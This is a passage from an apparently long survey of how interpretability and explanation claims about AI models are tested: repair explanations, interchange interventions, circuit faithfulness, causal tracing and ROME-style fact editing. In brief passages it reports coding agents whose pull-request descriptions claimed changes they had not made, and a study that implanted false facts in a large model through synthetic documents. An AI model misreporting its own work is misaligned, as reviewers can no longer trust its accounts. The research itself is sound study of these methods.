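Older models also showed a weak link between fix and explanation when they corrected students' programs. *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 named a real fault no more often when its corrected program passed the tests than when it failed. On one exercise the rates were 73% for programs that passed and 75% for those that failed, though the numbers of programs were small. In *Feedback-Generation for Programming Exercises With GPT-4* (2024), applying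 GPT-4's corrections gave a correct program in all but two cases, even though some corrections came with a wrong explanation.

The most detailed evidence concerns the reasoning that models write while they work, not explanations for a reader. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims that four models made about the code and the task in 400 runs on SWE-bench Pro. Of the 212 runs that solved their task, 205 contained at least one false claim. This is hardly surprising, given an average of 191 claims per run. Many of the false claims did no harm because the agent later corrected them or the patch didn't depend on them.

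Of the 188 runs that failed, 127 had a defect the researchers traced to a false claim. In one task, a model had to stop ordinary users of a web forum from creating reserved tags. It considered whether capital letters mattered and settled on "Probably exact." The forum software converts every tag to lower case, so a user could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". When the researchers replayed the failed runs and corrected one such claim just before submission, the agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 cases. This suggests the false claims caused the defects, although correcting a claim also shows the agent where to look.

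Wang and colleagues found no such claim behind the other 61 failures. Some of these show the reverse mismatch, where the reasoning was sound but the patch was bad. One model correctly listed a function among those it had to move to a new file, then deleted it from the old file but never added it to the new one. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) attributes 44% of failed repairs to a wrong diagnosis and 20% to a fix that required information the model couldn't see.

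A good diagnosis seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee success. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 48.5% of attempts on their own and in 70.9% when given an account of the chain of causes behind the bug.

An explanation can also describe the patch accurately and be wrong about the bug. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 changes that AI agents had submitted for review. An automatic score found a clear mismatch in 1.7% of them, but it missed nearly half of the mismatches in a sample that people had labelled. The most common problem was a description of changes the agent hadn't made. The mismatch rate doesn't measure whether the agents had diagnosed the bugs correctly.

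A wrong explanation is a reason to examine a patch more closely, but it doesn't show whether the model understood the bug. The model may have remembered the patch or tried changes until the tests passed, but it may also have understood the bug and described it badly.

### A model that defends the same mistake

MetaReJ most often missed a wrong explanation because the model stuck to it. Nguyen Tung and colleagues give the example of Lang-12, a bug in a Java function that generates random text. The caller can supply a list of characters to choose from, and the function fails to check whether that list is missing or empty. ThinkRepair blamed a different line, which tests whether two numbers are both 0, and changed its "and" to "or".

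For a variant that kept the bug, ThinkRepair again identified the same line as the cause and classified the explanation as applying to the original. For a variant without that line, it gave a different explanation and classified it as not applying to the original. Both answers follow the rules, so MetaReJ had no violation to flag. The program with the wrong value for gravity likewise passes every check on how its answers relate to each other.

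The wording of the questions may make this worse. The instructions tell the model that it is in an oral examination and must "defend" its "original repair decision". Nguyen Tung and colleagues don't report trying a neutral wording.

More capable models may not solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied trivia and science questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 attempts. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many consistent ones. Looking for disagreement between answers detected the consistent errors about as well as guessing. But different models rarely shared these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

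That suggests using a second model, and Nguyen Tung and colleagues tried having Claude Opus 4.5 decide whether the ten explanations applied to the original program. It caught slightly more of the wrong explanations from two of the three systems, but it also flagged more correct ones, and the MCC fell for all three. Claude never judged the original explanation, so this didn't fully test whether an outside model would notice the mistake.

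The model could also write a patch for each variant, and running the patched code would turn the check into a modification test. The original program's tests would still apply, because every variant is a damaged version of the same function. If the tests covered the real bug, a model that kept attributing it to the wrong line would fail, even if its explanations were consistent. A model could still pass with a poor explanation if it understood the bug.

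## Swapping internal states to test a proposed algorithm in a neural network

MetaReJ tests a model's explanation of a bug by changing the buggy program. Researchers can test their own explanations of a neural network in a similar way. If they claim that a network follows a certain algorithm, they should be able to predict its output after a specific change to its activations. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another input. This is a prediction test, but it also resembles a modification test because the researcher has to find the right activations to change.

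### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher proposes that the network first computes a + b, holds the result at some location, and then adds c. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the location, which should stand for 9.
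3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite the activations at the location with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

The network would never normally output 12 for (1, 2, 3), so a 12 is good evidence that the location holds a sum the network later uses. But it is poor evidence about which sum, because each number in the second input is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first, so swapping in any two of them adds 6. The table below, calculated for illustration, shows the output expected under different claims about the location, first for a swap from (4, 5, 6) and then for a swap from (4, 5, 9).

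| What the location holds | Output after swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after swap from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

A researcher therefore needs many pairs of inputs. If a, b and c are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. The claim is exactly right only if every swap gives the predicted output.

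Real networks rarely match the algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange accuracy, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines as the share of swaps that have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. A network can answer every possible input correctly and still score below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network with two true/false inputs that was right on all four combinations. However, 6 of the 32 possible swaps gave an output the proposed algorithm didn't predict, for an interchange accuracy of 81.25%. Training the network on a failed swap raised this to 100% without changing any of its ordinary answers, so testing those answers could not have distinguished the two versions.

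### A test on a language model

Geiger and colleagues based the method on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some translation between their states makes interventions on the one match interventions on the other. (Causal tracing, which researchers use to look for stored facts, also copies activations between runs.)

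They tried it on BERT, an early language model they had trained further to judge whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT got 88.5% of new pairs right, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older type of network.

The proposed algorithm works out how each phrase in one sentence relates to its counterpart in the other, then combines these relations. In a simpler pair, "every baker eats bread" entails "every angry baker eats bread" because angry bakers are a subset of bakers. If a researcher swaps in the state from a pair whose second phrase is broader, the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "neither", because what is true of every angry baker may not be true of every baker.

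Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples and tested swaps between all one million ordered pairs, for each relation and each location where BERT might represent it. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap worked in both directions. BERT had a sizeable group for almost every relation, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. They picked the best location and the largest group after seeing the results, which favours the algorithm somewhat, but they did the same for the LSTM. The algorithm seems to describe what BERT does on part of the data.

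They also compared the swaps with probes, which are small models trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Probes could read the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. A probe can read information that the network never uses, so its success shows only that the activations correlate with that information.

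### Translating between the network and the algorithm

A network need not store a + b in separate units. Suppose it holds two activations, (a + b) + c and (a + b) − c. For the input (1, 2, 3) these are 6 and 0, and for (4, 5, 6) they are 15 and 3. Half their sum is a + b, and half their difference is c. To swap only a + b from the second input into the first, the researcher converts 6 and 0 into a + b = 3 and c = 3, replaces the value of a + b with 9, and converts back, which gives activations of 12 and 6.

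This conversion is linear, meaning it only multiplies activations by fixed numbers and adds the results. Researchers don't know the right conversion beforehand, so they use distributed alignment search, which adjusts a linear conversion, usually a rotation, until swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches for it in the network.

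The search can mislead, because a powerful enough conversion might produce the right outputs whatever the network does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the conversion can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that some setting of the activations produces each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps.

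The theorem holds roughly because every input leaves distinct activations, which a conversion can treat as a label for that input, like a row number in the LOOK-UP table of falling distances. When a researcher combines part of the state for (4, 5, 6) with the rest of the state for (1, 2, 3), the conversion can send that combination to activations that produce 12, even if the network computed b + c first. Sutter and colleagues compare their construction to extreme overfitting.

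They also found such conversions in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. With a flexible, non-linear conversion, interchange accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights. The researchers could also fit the algorithm to two small trained models that had never learned the task. Linear conversions came close to 100% only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

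In practice, training does not always achieve what the theorem says is possible. On a task about matching pairs of objects, one of the three algorithms the researchers tried stayed at about 50%, roughly chance, even with non-linear conversions. They suspected that their conversions were still not powerful enough.

### Asking for predictions about new cases

One reply to the objection is to test the conversion on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the conversion on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed the problem, so the choice of test cases matters a great deal, as it does in research on transfer.

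Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but argue that it is a less serious problem than it seems. Even a contrived conversion lets a researcher control the network and correctly answer the what-if questions that the algorithm raises. They are therefore willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much. People nearly always want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't examined, and a contrived conversion helps little with that.

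Their example is a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and can tell whether the two pairs are alike in this respect: both match or both differ. If the child compares the shapes, compares the faces and then compares the two results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the original explanation was too broad.

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) had already tested for this sort of generality in Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. The task was to judge whether a price lies between two limits. The researchers found that Alpaca solves it with two true/false variables, and the match between this algorithm and the model held up when they changed the inputs and the instructions. A conversion that merely labelled the training inputs would be unlikely to survive such changes.

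Another reply is to allow only linear conversions, which the theorem doesn't cover. Geiger, Harding and Icard see some merit in this, because later parts of a network can easily read information that is stored linearly. But some networks store information non-linearly, and a researcher who allows only linear conversions would miss it.

### Linear conversions can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) made the second reply less convincing. The paper studies how the language model Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. If a researcher swaps in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, the algorithm predicts 81.

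Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear conversion found something that behaved like it. The researchers then deleted the two dimensions that the conversion used. Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently had little need for the supposed carry variable when it added normally. (Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the researchers treat this as strong evidence and not as proof.)

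The researchers attribute this to the conversion joining two unrelated directions in activation space. Moving along one raises or lowers the answer by 10. Activations along the other merely differ between sums with a carry and sums without one. Once the conversion joins the two directions, swapping the second also shifts the first, so the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

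To show how easily this happens, the researchers invented a nonsensical grammar rule in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject takes a plural one, as in "the woman are". Pythia-1b, a small language model, handles normal English agreement and doesn't need this rule, but a linear conversion still let them push its choice of verb in the direction the rule predicts. When they looked for the real rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, the activations formed a visibly different pattern, so inspecting the geometry can help detect parasites.

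Sutter and colleagues conclude that high interchange accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a correct account of a network. The same caution applies to methods for steering networks. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) trained a method of altering activations that made a network give the researcher's chosen answer to 94.8% of new requests. This result alone doesn't show how the network normally arrives at its answers.

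### Networks with known mechanisms

Checking these methods on networks whose workings are already known would help. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. The researchers made 100 networks from each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. They then compared the networks' activations without proposing any algorithm, using a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorters and counters, so comparing activations revealed a difference that task accuracy did not.

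Other researchers look for circuits, small sets of components and connections that are supposed to do a particular job. To test a circuit, they replace the signals on all the connections outside it, for example with signals from another input. They then measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the output still matches the full network's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether the more faithful circuit is the better one. It used four tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits in pretrained language models, and ten from InterpBench, a benchmark of networks built around known mechanisms.

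For each task, four automatic methods proposed circuits of the same size. The researchers compared these circuits in pairs and counted one as better if it gave the right answer more often on new prompts. For most tasks, the right answer was the one the full network gave. In the language models, the worse circuit was rated more faithful in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. On InterpBench, the range was 2.5% to 16.2%.

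These errors were mostly small. In the language models, when the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was the worse one, it was worse by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. There were only 100 test prompts, so a one-point difference is a single prompt, and chance probably explains some of the errors. The problem grew when the researchers replaced outside signals with zeros. The circuit with the higher score was then the worse one in 38% to 44% of pairs, and for one method the average gap was nearly 12 points.

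Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacements were disturbing the circuits they were meant to isolate. They selected 100 pairs whose faithfulness rankings were wrong on two separate sets of prompts, and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking of 96 pairs. They tried up to 50 combinations of signals for each pair, which makes success easier, but they counted a combination only if it also worked on the second set of prompts.

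The study scored circuits by their answers, so it doesn't report how often the methods found the known mechanisms. Its results suggest that this would be hard to judge from answers alone. On one InterpBench task, the known mechanism gave the same answer as the full network 97.8% of the time. One method proposed 30 different circuits of the same size for that task, and all of them agreed with the full network 100% of the time, so a researcher choosing by agreement would have preferred any of them to the known mechanism.

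### The choice of intervention

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) examines how much conclusions depend on how researchers intervene. It uses flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of the neurons in real flies. The model has 604 types of connection, few enough to disable each in turn and measure how the model's perception of motion changes. This is often impractical in larger networks, so researchers use a faster method that estimates the effect of each connection.

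Researchers can disable a connection by setting its signal to zero or by replacing the signal with its average over other film clips. When the estimates and the measurements both used averages, their rank correlation was 0.872, where 1 means that they put the connections in the same order. When the estimates assumed zeros but the measurements used averages, it fell to 0.126. Even then, the estimates were fairly good at picking out the most important connections. On average, the estimated top 20 included about 10 of the true top 20, compared with about 13 when the interventions matched.

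A poor choice of replacement can also make a meaningless circuit look impressive. In one experiment, Dhawan replaced signals with their averages over the same clip the model was watching. In 16 of 20 cases, a search then found a tiny circuit, typically with four or five connections, that reproduced most of the model's responses. Only 3 of those 16 circuits contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The other 13 could pass the test without one because the replacement signals carried information about the clip.

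Conclusions also varied between the 50 versions of Flyvis, which have the same wiring and were trained on the same task. Dhawan silenced the T4 and T5 cells, which real flies use to detect motion, and checked whether each version still responded normally to eight clips. Forty versions responded normally to at most two clips, but two versions responded normally to six. Silencing these cells also removes some of the direct inputs to the model's final stage, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how the 40 versions depend on them, but it does show that a researcher who studied only one version could have reached the wrong conclusion about the others.

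## Editing stored facts and behaviours in language models

An interchange intervention changes a network's activations for one input and leaves its weights alone. Researchers can also edit the weights, which makes the change last. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used such edits to test an account of where language models store facts. They wrote that if they could make a model place the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris, however the question is worded and without changing where it places other landmarks, this "would demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms". This modification test assesses the researchers' own understanding, specifically their claim that a particular part of the network holds the fact, known as a localization.

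### Tracing a fact

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations, called a hidden state, for each one. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The attention part of a layer copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately.

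Causal tracing looks for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally and record its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. It has lost most of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
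3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded activations and let the model carry on from there.

The tracing effect is the difference between the probabilities in the last two runs:

Tracing effect = p(o | s_noise, r, v) − p(o | s_noise, r)

Here o is the true answer, s_noise is the noised subject, r is the relation ("is in the city of") and v is the restored activation at a particular token and layer. For instance, if restoring v raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the drop caused by the noise. In practice, researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, such as ten in the Space Needle example.

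Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

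### Writing a new fact with ROME

To test this idea, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats part of an MLP as a memory. A matrix of weights, W, turns one list of numbers, the key k, into another, the value Wk. The key represents the subject, and the value carries what the model recalls about it. ROME moves the Space Needle to Paris in three steps:

1. Find the key k* for "Space Needle" by averaging the relevant activations over a set of short texts that end with the name.
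2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when v* replaces the MLP's output. The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. Change W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The new matrix is W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*). The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text.

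As a toy example of the formula, suppose keys and values have only two numbers, W leaves every key unchanged, and C is the identity matrix, so it drops out. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), and the search has found that its value should be (3, 1). The edit then adds (2, 1) times the key's first number to each value. The key (1, 0) now gives (3, 1), and the key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But a landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) now gets (1.8, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8), so an edit can also change the values for other subjects with similar keys.

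### Scoring an edit

Testers check the edited statement, rewordings of it, and "neighbours", which are subjects that share the old answer and should keep it. For the Space Needle, a neighbour might be Pike Place Market, also in Seattle. Hase and colleagues use scores that normally run from 0 to 1. If p is the probability of the new, false answer before the edit and p′ is its probability afterwards, then:

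- The rewrite score is (p′ − p) / (1 − p) for the edited statement, which is the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved.
- The paraphrase score is the same quantity for reworded prompts, averaged over several of them.
- The neighborhood score is 1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|) for a neighbour. It is 1 if nothing changed and 0 if the probability changed as much as it could.

If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" as the Space Needle's location from 0.02 to 0.90, the rewrite score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. If it also raises the probability of "Paris" for Pike Place Market from 0.02 to 0.30, the neighborhood score is about 0.71.

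Meng and colleagues had used simpler versions, which count how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one (or, for neighbours, the reverse). In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME scored 99.9% on the edited statements, 99.1% on rewordings and 78.9% on neighbours. The unedited model scored 83.0% on neighbours, so ROME did little damage to them. Fine-tuning the model, by training it further on the new statement, scored 100%, 96.6% and 10.3%, so it changed nearly all the neighbours as well as the target.

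One edit changed GPT-2 XL so that it would say the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model then wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, but its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed the same. With two other editing methods, the model also described Millikan as working in medicine.

The researchers also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, roughly the same places that tracing had identified. They took this agreement as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

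### Editing a fact where it isn't

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, for 652 facts that GPT-J got right. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but tracing located many of the facts well away from that layer, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME could still change them. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers tracing effect and editing success were hardly related.

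The researchers then found that the layer ROME had edited explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the others, because ROME worked almost perfectly everywhere but the last layer. That left little variance for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these set-ups, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still never added more than 3.2 points. It helped most in a task designed to imitate tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

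An edit can work in the wrong place because every layer adds to the same hidden states, so a large enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. Someone who wants the LOOK-UP program to report a wrong distance can either change the table or leave it alone and add a line that replaces the result. Hase and colleagues state their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

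They still see value in tracing, which drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and that does seem to be a good place to edit. But they think tracing shows where a model carries information during a normal run, which is a different question from where to intervene. GPT-J is an old and very small model, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest, but the distinction is still relevant because researchers still use successful edits as evidence of where a fact is stored.

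### Sixteen random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the same question about a behaviour, truth-telling. They used Alpaca-7B, whose attention layers contain 1,024 units called heads. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then shifts those heads' activations towards "true" as the model generates text.

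The test used questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model could not do well by refusing to answer.

Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure on 16 random selections of 16 heads each. These did far worse than the probed heads, and many had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Taken alone, the successful edit and this comparison would have supported the localization.

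But the same activations had determined which heads to use and which direction to push them, so the direction may have been poorly chosen at heads with poor probes. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads, using a training procedure that makes truthful answers more probable relative to false ones and letting it alter only the output of those heads. Optimized edits at the 16 probed heads made the model about as truthful as training without that restriction did, but optimized edits at randomly selected heads often worked just as well.

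Because 16 heads arguably give an optimizer a lot of freedom, Wang and Veitch sampled 24 single heads at random and optimized an edit at each. Edits at five of these heads matched the unrestricted training, and none of the five heads had an accurate probe.

If those 24 heads are typical, about 213 of the model's 1,024 heads would pass the test, and they can't all be the one place where the model stores truthfulness. Passing still gives some information, since 19 of the 24 failed. The edit could write only to the chosen head, but its strength at each moment could depend on the activations of all 32 heads in the same layer, so an edit to a random head may have used information from a better one. The probed heads also kept a slight advantage when the model chose between fixed answers instead of writing its own. A weaker claim about the probed heads could therefore still be true, but the successful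 edit does not support that claim either.

### Why a strong optimizer makes success uninformative

A successful edit is evidence for a location only to the extent that the same edit would have failed elsewhere. The simple push often succeeded at the probed heads and rarely at random ones, so its success seemed to be evidence that the probed heads were involved in truthfulness. An optimizer, however, keeps adjusting the edit until the score stops improving. Later layers can already produce truthful answers, so the optimizer only has to find some change in a head's output that leads those layers to do so. It finds one for most selections of 16 heads, whether or not those heads are involved in truthfulness.

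A weak edit can fail even at the right location because the edit itself is poorly chosen. Optimizing the edit makes failures more informative, because if even the best edit at a location can't change the behaviour, that location probably doesn't control it. But successes become less informative, because an optimized edit can also work at the wrong location. Researchers who optimize their edits therefore need to run the same optimizer at other locations for comparison.

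This objection also applies to ROME, because its second step searches for any value that produces "Paris". In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a tiny, meaningless change to a picture so that a network misidentifies it. Both procedures search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. If the comparison is right, an edit may attach the word "Paris" to the words "Space Needle" while changing little else that the model would need to treat the tower as being in Paris.

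### Do the consequences change too?

Liu and colleagues tested this with negation. One of their edits changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the prompt ends in "is not".

They tested nine editing methods on two models, making 2,000 edits per data set. One method was MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers. On one data set, Llama-3-8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the plain prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. They also edited the model with negated statements, such as that a person's mother tongue is *not* English. The model nonetheless gave the negated answer, "English" in this example, to 81.5% of the plain prompts.

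The size of the problem varied widely. For the same method and model, the rate on negated prompts was 87% on another data set and only 6% on a third, so the researchers' term "collapse" doesn't fit every case. Part of the problem may also come from a general weakness with negation. A second test avoids that difficulty by asking whether the new statement is true or false. Qwen2.5-7B, edited with MEMIT, produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but called the new statement true only 37.3% of the time, which is below chance. It seems to have relied on the old fact when judging the statement.

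Other tests require a model to combine the edited fact with one it already knew. For example, a model edited to say that the tallest building in the world is the Eiffel Tower should answer that the country with the tallest building is France. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-J such two-step questions after ROME edits and prompted it to answer without writing out the steps. After an edit at layer 5, the model scored 100% on the edited statement and 99.5% on rewordings, but only 16.1% on the two-step questions. The table shows how the result depended on the layer and on whether the edited fact was needed for the first or second step.

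| Layers edited | Correct when edited fact comes first | Correct when edited fact comes second | Neighborhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

According to He and colleagues, this pattern arises because the model works out the first step in early layers and the second in later ones, so an edit at layer 5 may store a fact too early for the second step to use it. Writing the fact into six layers nearly doubled the average, to 31.6%, but ruined the answers about neighbours. The location of the edit therefore matters here, although the usual scores at layer 5 did not show this.

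In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both whether edits change the related facts they should and whether they leave other facts intact. If an edit moves an athlete to another team, for example, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality shouldn't. On average across five editing methods on GPT-J, edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. By this measure, ROME and its successors look much less precise than the original neighborhood scores suggested, because those scores cover facts about other subjects rather than other facts about the same subject.

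*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also found that edits succeeded far more often than reasoning based on them, especially in smaller models. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) regards failures like these as predictable, because editors assume without checking that an effect found in one context will carry over to others. Education researchers would call this a problem of transfer.

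A larger model and a different method gave better results. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then asked the model for things that depend on the fact, such as code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.

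Models edited with AlphaEdit, another descendant of ROME, mostly failed to apply the new fact. Models trained on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, usually did apply it. They generally kept to it even when warned that their training had included something false. The exceptions were mainly facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity with the wrong exponent. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a slight disadvantage because it handles single statements, so the researchers had to split the stories they wanted to implant into sentences.

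Training a model on documents doesn't require knowing where it stores the fact being edited. If an edit made this way carries through to distant consequences of the fact, that is good evidence that the model has taken up the fact, but it doesn't show that the editor knows where the fact is stored or how the model uses it.

### What edits can still show

Editing is still useful as a test, but these problems limit what can safely be inferred from it. If changing one part of a model changes a behaviour, that doesn't establish that the behaviour was located there. An edit is better evidence if the researchers correctly predicted its effect, if it had few other effects, and if comparable edits elsewhere did not have the same effect.

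Two position papers from May 2026 propose standards along these lines. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge explanations of models by what people can do with them. For explanations that lead to a change in a model's output, they set out four criteria:

- The change should work better than ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, not only better than other interpretability methods.
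- Intervening on the identified components should produce the predicted change and leave unrelated behaviour intact.
- The finding should hold for other inputs, random seeds, architectures and model sizes.
- The component should explain the behaviour better than alternative components do.

Alpaca's 16 probed heads failed the last of these. Orgad and colleagues still cite ROME as a success, because an idea about how MLPs work led to a practical editing method. That can be true even if tracing doesn't show which layer to edit.

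Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, say that claims about a model's internal workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if the same mechanism appears across runs and under changed conditions, and predictive if it implies what will happen in cases nobody has examined. The researchers assessed four families of methods, including probing, and found that none met all three standards.

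They describe a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el" when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man a doctor, the neuron may be responding to doctors or to men. Editing the neuron would have the same effect in either case. Only testing the model on new sentences, about female doctors or men in other jobs, can show whether it is biased or is correctly detecting the person's gender.

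Some recent studies follow such standards and report the failures that result. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tested small edits meant to stop models from repeating themselves endlessly. Before the test, the researchers selected five random edits for each model, matched to the chosen edit in layer and size. In one model, the chosen edit left loops in 2 of 48 texts, compared with 4 to 8 for the random edits. In a smaller model, the chosen edit left loops in 1 text and the random edits left them in 0 to 2, so the study doesn't claim that the chosen neurons were special in that model.

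Matching the random comparison components by layer and type matters because some layers and types affect nearly everything a model does. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), 24 components seemed to carry a cue from the prompt into a model's explanation of its decision. Their effect was 2.42 times that of random components, but the finding then failed a check on separate examples with thresholds set beforehand.

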